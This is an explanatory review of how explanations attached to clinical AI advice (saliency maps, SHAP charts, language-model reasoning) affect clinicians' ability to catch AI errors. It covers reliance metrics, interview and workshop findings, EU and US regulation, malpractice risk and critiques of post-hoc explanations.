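# Human oversight of clinical AI through explanations: what clinicians need, who is helped and what training adds

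## Following or overriding AI advice: the task and the terms

Clinical AI systems give doctors and nurses advice, such as a diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a recommended treatment. The clinician makes the final decision, and hospitals, and increasingly the law, expect the clinician to catch the system's mistakes. Developers often attach an explanation to the advice, on the theory that clinicians who can see the reasons for it can judge whether it is sound. Researchers disagree about whether this works and how much it depends on who the clinician is and what training they have had.

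A physician is looking at the chest X-ray of a patient who is short of breath. A hazy area covers the base of one lung. It could be pneumonia, which calls for antibiotics, or fluid from a failing heart, which calls for drugs that remove the fluid. The physician leans towards heart failure, but an AI system classifies the same image as pneumonia. The physician must follow or override this advice without knowing which reading is correct.

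Experiments have closely reproduced this situation. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised by the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet (2024), clinicians at hospitals in 13 states saw a series of AI predictions with or without explanations. They judged how likely it was that a patient's respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

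### The systems that give the advice

The system in the pneumonia example is an image classifier, which takes in a scan or photograph and returns a label, usually with a score. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a hospital where the chest X-ray software displayed an overall abnormality score, an abbreviation for the type of lesion, and a marked region showing the lesion's location. About 69% of the doctors surveyed named the location among the things they mainly looked at, and about half named the overall score.

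Other systems work from the patient's record. A risk score gives the probability of an event, such as a patient deteriorating overnight. A treatment recommender proposes an action. With these systems, a clinician can sometimes follow the advice only partly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) deals with a recommender for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each treatment plan combines a volume of fluid with a dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so the possible plans form a grid. A clinician can choose a plan that the AI mentioned, one a single square away, or one further away, and the experimenters counted these choices separately.

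Language models, the most recent of the three kinds, take a written description of the case, sometimes with images, and answer in prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The explanation and the advice arrive in the same block of text, so the reader has to separate them.

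### Four outcomes, and the names for them

Whatever the system, its advice is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows it or overrides it.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | The clinician catches the AI's error |

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and overriding it when it is incorrect. Over-reliance means following incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which some papers call disuse, means rejecting correct advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good outcome requires avoiding both failures, and that a clinician can easily avoid one by committing the other. For example, a physician who overrides all advice avoids over-reliance but also rejects any advice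 that is correct.

A physician who catches the AI's error can still make the wrong diagnosis. They may rightly reject "pneumonia" but write down "heart failure" when the patient has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one only when there are two possible answers.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This habit produces over-reliance in particular cases, but over-reliance can also occur without it. A physician can study the film carefully and still be convinced by the AI's wrong answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) ties automation bias to one pattern, in which the clinician's first judgement was right, the AI was wrong, and the clinician switched.

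The same authors separate reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. A clinician who trusts a system in general may still override it for a particular patient. The difference matters because much of the medical literature measures trust. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies. Their inventory of what the studies measured lists 29 under trust and two under reliance, though a few others touch on reliance.

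The term "appropriate reliance" is less settled than the table above suggests. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the table's definition as common but notes that the literature does not define the term well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, only two of which used people with expertise in the task or in AI, and found three ways of scoring the same behaviour. The traditional way compares only the advice and the final decision. The "appropriateness" view also takes into account what the person thought before seeing the advice, and counts only cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. The "dominance" view is based on whether the technology changed the person's mind for better or worse.

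The first opinion matters because a final answer can match the AI's advice without being changed by it, as when a physician had already settled on pneumonia before the AI suggested it. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where the human and the AI recommend different things. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this idea to data from several earlier experiments. Where participants answered before seeing the advice, it keeps only the cases in which they disagreed with the AI and calculates the share who switched, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where participants saw the advice from the start, it uses a control group without AI to estimate how many would have disagreed.

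A simpler measure, the "following rate", is the share of cases in which the clinician's final answer matches the AI advice, again calculated separately for correct and incorrect advice. It includes some cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer without the advice. However, it doesn't require an initial opinion from the clinician, so it can be used when clinicians see the advice and the image together, as they often do in practice.

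### What the clinician sees

The term "explanation" covers very different displays. The simplest, a confidence score, puts a number beside the answer, such as "pneumonia, 87%", but hardly counts as an explanation because it gives no reasons. It is a form of reliability information, meaning figures or signals about how often the AI is right, either overall or on cases like the present one. A physician might sensibly check a 55% answer more carefully than a 95% one, provided the scores match how often the model is right.

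A saliency map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, a 2025 review, showed doctors a typical example, a heatmap on a brain MRI that highlighted the features behind the label "tumour". On the pneumonia film, the physician would hope to find the colour on the hazy area, but it may be somewhere else. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations for the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Even when the colour is in the right place, it doesn't show what about that region influenced the model.

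For models that work from records, the usual display is a list of influential variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, each with a bar showing how far it pushed the estimate up or down. Many of these lists come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each variable. Clinicians in cardiovascular care discussed such a chart in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026). One expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most and was pleased that the chart showed this. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. A third wanted the chart to include normal ranges, which would help because a long bar beside a laboratory result does not show whether the result is abnormal.

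A similar-case explanation shows past cases that the model rates as similar to the current one, along with their diagnoses. The physician would see the new X-ray next to several old ones labelled "pneumonia" and could consider whether the resemblance is real or superficial.

Some systems explain themselves in clinical concepts, which are findings that clinicians already name and can check. For the pneumonia film, the explanation might read "consolidation in the right lower lobe, no pleural effusion, heart of normal size". The physician can check each finding on the image and disagree with one of them. The skin-cancer system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) lists the melanoma characteristics it has detected and outlines their locations in white on the photograph of the lesion.

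Language models explain their advice in free text, and the form varies a good deal. In one of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. The plain version of the advice gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Across all the cases, these plain answers averaged about 63 words, and any explanation in them sometimes just paraphrased the case. A second version was a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five candidates with a few lines on why each did or did not fit. The third was a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the model writes out step-by-step reasoning with its answer. It went through the symptoms, the scans and the history of blindness in turn before concluding that the woman had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The chain-of-thought texts averaged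 about 189 words, so a radiologist who wants to check every step has about three times as much to read as with the plain version.

### One answer or the whole system

All of these displays can explain a single output, such as why the system returned "pneumonia" for a particular patient. Researchers call this a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, such as what data its developers trained it on, which variables carry the most weight across all patients and what rules it applies. A list of influential variables can be either local or global. It shows what drove one patient's risk estimate when it is computed for that patient, and what the model tends to respond to when it is averaged over thousands of patients.

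Global and local explanations are useful at different moments. A physician can receive a global explanation before seeing the first patient, and it might prompt extra suspicion of a certain kind of film, but it cannot show whether the system is wrong about a particular film. A local explanation concerns the case at hand, though a physician who knows nothing about the system may struggle to interpret it. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 69 used only local explanations, four used only global ones and nine used both.

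### Why average accuracy does not measure oversight

Many experiments compare how often clinicians are right with and without an explanation. This comparison can be misleading about how well clinicians supervise the AI, as a short formula shows.

Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let f_r be the share of cases in which the clinician follows the advice when it is right, and f_w the share in which the clinician follows it when it is wrong. When the clinician does not follow, assume that they decide alone and are right with probability h. Then:

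> final accuracy = p[f_r + (1 - f_r)h] + (1 - p)(1 - f_w)h

When the AI's advice is right, clinicians who follow it always decide correctly, and those who override it may still reach the same answer on their own. When the advice is wrong, clinicians who follow it always make an error, so only those who override it and then find the right answer themselves decide correctly.

Now suppose that h is 0.6 and that clinicians follow 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Someone adds a persuasive explanation, and the two rates rise to 97% and 60%. (These numbers are illustrative. They are not estimates from any experiment.)

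| AI accuracy | Explanation | Final accuracy | Wrong advice followed, per 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | No | 85.2% | 60 |
| 80% | Yes | 83.8% | 120 |
| 95% | No | 93.3% | 15 |
| 95% | Yes | 95.1% | 30 |

The explanation has the same effect on clinicians' behaviour in both halves of the table, and they accept twice as many of the AI's errors as before. Average accuracy falls with the weaker AI but rises with the stronger one, so an experimenter would conclude that the explanation does harm or that it helps, depending on which AI they tested.

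The explanation raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.028 when the advice is right and lowers it by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 when the advice is wrong. The loss is a little over six times the gain, so the explanation raises the average when right advice outnumbers wrong advice by more than that ratio, which happens once the AI's accuracy passes about 87%. In the extreme case, a clinician who approves everything from the 95% AI without looking scores 95.0%, more than the 93.3% of the clinician who was catching most of the errors.

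The formula uses one value of h throughout, although the cases the AI gets wrong may well be harder for people too. It also counts as "following" only those cases where the clinician adopts the advice, so an experimenter will see the final answer match the advice somewhat more often than f_r. The result doesn't depend on either simplification. If there are only two possible answers, overriding right advice is always an error and overriding wrong advice is always correct, so h drops out. The same following rates then take accuracy from 86.0% down to 85.6% with the weaker AI, and from 89% up to about 94% with the stronger one.

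Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work through the two-answer version. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and the human follows its advice on seven. If those are the seven right ones, the human scores 100%. If the three overrides all fall on right advice, the human scores 40%, despite following the AI just as often. They also imagine two interventions that would look equally good on average accuracy, because each raises it from 50% to 60%. The first cuts the share of advice followed from 50% to 30%, and the human overrides every wrong recommendation. The second raises that share to 90%, and the few remaining overrides are all mistakes.

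An average score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way, because it also rises when people simply follow more advice and most of that advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that combines several types of data, written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that participants got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Detecting such an improvement requires separate rates for how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

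## The view that clinicians need explanations to supervise AI

Many clinicians, ethicists and developers believe that nobody can supervise an AI system without knowing why it gives the advice it gives. Their argument starts from responsibility:

1. The clinician is responsible for the decision, whatever the AI advised.
2. To be responsible for following or overriding advice, a person must be able to judge it.
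3. Judging advice requires knowing its grounds, meaning the reasons that support it.
4. The system must therefore show the clinician the grounds of its advice.

Few people dispute that the clinician is responsible, since hospitals and courts already treat them that way. The argument that a responsible clinician must also be able to judge the AI's advice rests on fairness. If the physician in the pneumonia example gives antibiotics to a patient with a failing heart, it seems wrong to blame them for an AI error they had no way to detect. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "liability sink" for clinicians who take the blame for mistakes they could neither understand nor prevent.

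The claim that clinicians must know the reasons for advice in order to judge it is more contested. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, review the philosophical dispute. Alex London argues that doctors often succeed without knowing why something works, relying on associations that trials have confirmed, and that accuracy should therefore come before explanation. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Critics including Christian Herzog reply that accuracy alone cannot justify trust, which also requires reasons and someone accountable for them.

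London's argument justifies using AI better than it explains how to supervise it. A trial can show that a system is right 90% of the time, which may be enough reason to buy it. But a physician reading an X-ray has to decide whether the system is wrong about that X-ray. The overall accuracy is the same for every X-ray, so it doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

The word "grounds" is also ambiguous. It can mean the process that led the model to its output or the evidence that the output is correct. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that only the evidence matters for a single decision. Suppose an X-ray model responds to a texture invisible to humans, and a separate program points out a consolidation that is visible on the film. The program has misdescribed how the model works, but the physician can still check the diagnosis against the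 consolidation. On this version of the view, clinicians need something to check the answer against, whether or not it describes how the system works.

### When checking costs less than accepting

Clinicians are short of time, and checking an AI's answer takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of doing a task alone or verifying the AI's answer against the ease of accepting its advice. In this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes verification easy enough to be worth doing.

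A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. As before, p is the AI's accuracy. Let L be the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units. If a check always catches an error, it is worthwhile when:

> c < (1 - p)L

The right-hand side is the average loss from accepting everything. Suppose L is 100. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check is worth making when it takes less than 20 units of effort, measured on the same scale as L. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the check must take less than 5. So as the AI improves, an explanation must be easier to check for a busy person to bother with it. Using the explanation must also take less effort than working the case out from scratch, or it adds nothing.

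Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. These results support the theory well. Mazes are unusual, though, in that anyone can trace a highlighted path and see whether it reaches the exit.

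Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in published experiments. Their table covers 29 tasks, and they judged that the explanation allowed verification in only five, including mazes and trivia questions. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Teams also did better in three of the other 24 tasks, but they did so without the explanations too. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. The only clinical decision in the table, sepsis treatment, was among the failures.

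Some clinical advice meets the condition. US regulatory guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more toxic when potassium is low. The doctor can open the laboratory result and confirm the problem in seconds, while searching every patient's record for such conflicts would take far longer. However, the doctor can only verify warnings that appear, because there is nothing to look at when the software gives none. Fok and Weld point out that mazes have the same limitation, since a broken path does not prove that there is no way out.

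A sepsis treatment recommender does not meet the condition. If it proposes a larger dose of vasopressor and lists blood pressure, lactate and age as the most influential variables, the doctor can confirm all three values and still not know whether the dose is right. To find out, they would have to reason through the whole treatment decision, which is the work the advice was meant to save. Even the patient's later recovery wouldn't show whether the dose was right, because nobody sees what a different dose would have done.

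The heatmap on the pneumonia film falls between these cases. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer model that highlights an artefact outside the lung, which would justify suspicion. But they expect such obvious flaws to be rare, because a model can make a wrong prediction for a reason that looks credible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a suspicious doctor may then reject a correct answer.

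### What clinicians ask for

If the argument from responsibility is right, clinicians should feel the lack of explanations themselves, and they generally do. In an early and influential study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were still in training. The interviewers asked each doctor to imagine a system that contradicted their own impression. The intensive care scenario was an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency scenario was a high-risk score for a patient who seemed generally well.

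All ten wanted to know which clinical features the model had used and whether these agreed with medical evidence. Emergency doctors wanted the important features to direct their attention to particular aspects of a patient, while intensive care doctors wanted to see what had changed in the patient's condition over time. Neither group found similar past cases very useful when time was short, although some doctors thought these could help with a difficult diagnosis. Many also wanted a certainty score, partly because they already received too many alarms.

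Individual doctors in the two experience groups gave different reasons. One trainee said an unexplained number would influence their decision less than one they understood. A senior intensive care doctor wanted to know the weights in the model's equation but thought too much detail would be unhelpful. A senior emergency doctor would be nervous if the model departed from the hospital's protocol and nobody knew why. These views come from ten people, most of whom already knew something about machine learning, responding to systems they had to imagine.

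More recent studies let clinicians try a working system. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they used a model that predicts which treatment programme suits a patient. The psychologists valued plots of the model's uncertainty, lists of factors for and against each prediction, and scores in the format of familiar questionnaires. They were willing to rely on the model for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted ongoing data on how well it performed.

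Zhu and colleagues watched 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics use a system that charts a patient's risk over time, lists the main risk factors and adds a written recommendation. Junior clinicians tended to use the system to structure their own analysis, while senior clinicians explored the data more actively and looked for flaws in the AI's logic. The clinicians also asked for more than explanations, such as suggested follow-up tests and links to guidelines when a finding was surprising. It is less clear what nurses need, because the interviews in Toronto were with doctors and those in Denmark were with psychologists.

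### The Geneva workshops

In the most systematic recent attempt to find out what people want, Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. They selected 31 of 44 applicants, and four more people joined later. Only 11 of the original 31 were health professionals. The rest included patients, carers, medical students, software developers and administrative staff. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session.

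In the first workshop, which was open-ended, participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what would make it transparent, producing 275 comments. For the second, the organisers drew up 26 possible requirements, or "indicators", from sources including the EU AI Act, and participants sorted them into essential, useful and accessory. Eighteen remained, and the organisers later restored two more, on data confidentiality and patient consent, to make 20. In the third workshop, participants considered five uses of AI, from a public chatbot to treatment recommendations, and rated how much transparency they would need on each indicator before accepting each use. They repeated the ratings in the fourth, after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on how explanation methods work and where they fail. They held a discussion with lawyers in the fifth and voted on concrete solutions in the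 sixth.

The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked clearly first in the card sort, where 84% of participants classed it as essential and none as accessory. The ratings on the ten-point scale differed slightly from this result, as a selection of the indicators shows.

| Indicator | Rated essential | Minimum transparency needed, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review of the decision | 84% | 8.2 |
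| Model's confidence level | 68% | 8.7 |
| Factors that determined the output | 68% | 8.6 |
| Documentation of training data | 68% | 7.6 |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% | 8.2 |
| How the model works in general | 24% | 7.1 |

On the second measure, the model's confidence and the determining factors both ranked above human review. Participants evidently wanted explanations of individual outputs and cared much less about how the model works in general. But human review is a different kind of safeguard from an explanation, and its popularity makes it more important to know whether reviewers can catch errors.

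Participants set stricter requirements as the AI came closer to deciding a patient's care. The average minimum was 6.5 for a chatbot that informs patients, 7.2 for a tool that informs clinicians, 7.4 for triage and 7.7 for both diagnosis and treatment. The average rose by only 0.03 points from diagnosis to treatment, while individual answers typically varied by two to four points. But participants demanded the most human review, and the clearest account of the determining factors, for triage.

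The technical briefing made no substantial difference. Average ratings moved by at most a quarter of a point, and participants were no more reassured than before. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that teaching people about explanation methods cannot replace building transparency into a system, although they acknowledge testing only one short briefing. The published figures also pool the whole panel, so readers cannot tell whether the 11 health professionals wanted the same things as the patients and developers.

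### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have accepted part of the argument from responsibility, but neither group has required an explanation of every output.

In the EU, the main rules are in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Article 13 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. These systems must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation or person using the system, such as a hospital. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for systems that have no such ability.

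Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. For interpretation, it mentions taking into account the tools and methods available but does not require any particular tool. A hospital could plausibly meet these duties with good instructions, a validated confidence score and a clear way to override.

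The right to an explanation in Article 86 belongs to the person affected by a decision, not to the clinician. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for emergency patient triage. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk through medical device law instead, so a patient whose X-ray was misread would usually have no claim under Article 86.

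In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and changed the dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it relaxed a separate duty on staff AI literacy.

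Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, the right already applies. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so how much practical force the right has before December 2027 is debatable.

In the US, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device, and is not regulated as one, if it meets four criteria. One is that its purpose includes enabling a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that does not meet all four criteria can still reach the market, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

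The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last reissued on 29 January, is the current guidance on this test. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, which data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. Most of this information is about the whole system. The recommendation closest to explaining each output is that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. The guidance adds that seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient will help the clinician. The guidance is non-binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

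The test also leaves out much of the AI that raises the hardest supervision problems. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so a chest X-ray classifier is a device however well its output is explained. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. This is close to the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since an explanation gives no protection if nobody has time to check it. The guidance distinguishes a prediction of cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours from a longer-term estimate, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said in general when a decision becomes time-critical.

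| Rule | What it provides | Applies from | Explanation of every output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Article 13 | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret outputs | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU Article 14 | Means to oversee and override the system | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU Article 86 | Explanation of a decision to the affected person | August 2026, on the reading above | No, only on request |
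| US independent-review test | A basis that the clinician can review | December 2016 | No |

### Malpractice and the freedom to override

A legal power to override AI advice is worth less if using it is dangerous for the clinician. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports mock-jury experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who described their results in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

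Jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Some of these jurors would have found against the radiologist anyway, so the percentages don't measure the AI's effect. A smaller share of jurors sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI made errors.

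In both cases the AI was right, so jurors were judging doctors who had rejected correct advice. When radiologists make the decision, though, they don't know whether the AI is right. Nobody sues when they override a false alarm, but if the alarm was correct, the AI's warning becomes evidence against them.

Suppose, for illustration, that following up a flag does 1 unit of harm, counting money and anxiety, and that missing a real bleed does the patient 20 units of harm. Considering only these harms, a radiologist should override a flag that has less than a 5% chance of being right. If the radiologist adds a personal legal loss of 20 units for overriding a correct flag, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The radiologist then orders another scan for flags with a 2.5% to 5% chance of being right, despite considering it unnecessary. Bernstein calls this kind of overcorrection "defensive medicine" and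 worries about its cost to patients.

This weakens the premise of the argument from responsibility, because a doctor who expects to lose in court for disagreeing with the AI is not entirely free to decide. An explanation could help or hurt the doctor's defence. A radiologist who can show that the AI highlighted an artefact has a good reason for overriding it, but one who overrode a detailed and convincing explanation may look more careless than if there had been none. The Geneva participants rejected a proposal to record AI involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. Such a record would help a hospital learn from overrides, but a court could also use it to see when a doctor had gone against the system. The American Medical Association has called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

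### Do clinicians ask for what improves their decisions?

Designers who base explanations on interviews and workshops assume that what clinicians request will improve their decisions. This is the weakest premise in the case for explanations. Zhu and colleagues provide a small test of it. Their 16 clinicians assessed patients both with and without a system that offered much of what clinicians tend to ask for. With the system, they were more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. A study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, greater confidence without greater accuracy is a poor result for clinicians whose job is to notice errors.

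One reason for the gap may be how clinicians judge an explanation. The doctors in Toronto came to trust a tool when its output matched their expectations and the patient in front of them. This habit is sensible, but it fails when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. If the physician wrongly suspects heart failure and the AI wrongly agrees, an explanation that mentions an enlarged heart will seem excellent and make the error harder to correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite an experiment outside medicine in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

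Clinicians' requests are still useful evidence about what they will use, which matters because an explanation cannot improve a decision if nobody reads it. The Toronto doctors, for example, said that similar past cases would be a distraction in an emergency.

Clinicians may also want explanations for reasons other than improving accuracy. Tonekaboni et al. found that doctors saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A hospital could reasonably provide explanations for that purpose even if diagnoses did not improve, but it would need a different kind from the one Fok and Weld recommend. Any pointer to visible evidence can help a doctor check for pneumonia, whether or not the model relied on that evidence, but a doctor who tells a patient why the AI suggested pneumonia needs an account of what the model actually did.

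## The view that explanations persuade without informing

Some researchers accept that clinicians want explanations but doubt that current ones help anyone catch errors. In their view, a typical explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not the advice is correct. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made this case in 2021. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) urged regulators not to make explanations a condition of approval. Both groups would rather see evidence that a system works in practice, which is the standard applied to drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

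### Explanations made after the fact

Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system that people often confuse. An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a score that adds points for age and blood pressure, so its calculation is also its explanation. An "explainable" system, in their terminology, pairs a model too complicated for anyone to read (a "black box") with a second algorithm. Developers fit the second algorithm to the black box's outputs, not to the original patient data, until it roughly imitates them. The explanation that the clinician sees describes this second algorithm, and researchers call it a post-hoc explanation.

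Suppose a black box combines hundreds of variables to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating overnight. A second algorithm, used to explain the first, finds that a weighted sum of lactate, age and heart rate gives almost the same score for similar patients. The clinician reads that lactate drove the estimate. That may be true, or the black box may have responded to something that usually accompanies a high lactate, such as a doctor ordering the test three times in one evening.

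The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Babic and colleagues say such explanations give clinicians "ersatz understanding", the feeling that they understand the system while its workings remain hidden. They also worry that people fit a simple explanation into a story they already believe and become overconfident. Explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels of an image may produce a very different explanation.

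Rudin's argument is weaker than it seems, because an approximate explanation can still be accurate about the one thing a clinician needs. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out that scientists learn much from idealised models that are literally false. Human experts also rarely describe the process that produced their judgement, yet colleagues rely on their reasons. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

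But a clinician who can predict a model's output may still not know when the output is wrong. A physician might know that the system answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds a hazy area at the base of a lung, and still not know whether this patient has pneumonia. Hatherley and colleagues report that Ghassemi and her co-authors press this point, arguing that even a perfectly accurate account of how a model reached its answer does not show that anyone should believe the answer. Hatherley and colleagues concede this but note that it is true of explanations in general.

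There is also some evidence that people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Eiband and co-authors, who gave people "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information. People reported about as much trust in the advice as when the explanation was genuine. This result concerns trust, not what people did with the advice, but Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study by Vered and co-authors in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias.

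### What a saliency map leaves out

The sceptics' most common example is the saliency map. One common way to make one is to calculate how much the score for a label would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and then colour the pixels with the largest effect. Rudin writes that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

This limitation is serious for the physician with the pneumonia film, because a model that answered "pneumonia" and one that answered "heart failure" could highlight the same patch of haze. The physician already knows where the haze is and needs to find out what is causing it.

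In 2018, Adebayo and co-authors tested whether the maps are right about location by applying explanation methods to untrained neural networks. The internal settings of such a network are random, so a map of what it has learned should look meaningless. Hatherley and colleagues report that the methods could still produce reassuring pictures. A map can look sensible because it follows shapes visible in the image, and a clinician cannot tell this by looking at the map.

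A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta tested whether heat maps highlight the diseased area of an X-ray. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, they compared seven widely used saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the maps' overlap with the correct area was on average 24% worse than the human benchmark. For one method, Grad-CAM, the gap was widest when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape, and these are presumably the findings a tired radiologist is most likely to miss. Grad-CAM also located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

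Poor overlap between a heatmap and a lesion has two possible causes. The model may have used the lesion while the map highlighted something else, in which case the map is misleading. Or the model may have used something other than the lesion, in which case the map gives the overseer a necessary warning. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, criticises heatmaps for highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts. But if a model did base its cancer diagnosis on a pen mark, a map that highlights the mark helps the doctor by revealing this. A map that highlights the tumour when the model relied partly on the pen mark is more dangerous. The review calls this an "illusion of interpretability", and later work by Adebayo and co-authors found that explanations may fail to reveal such false cues.

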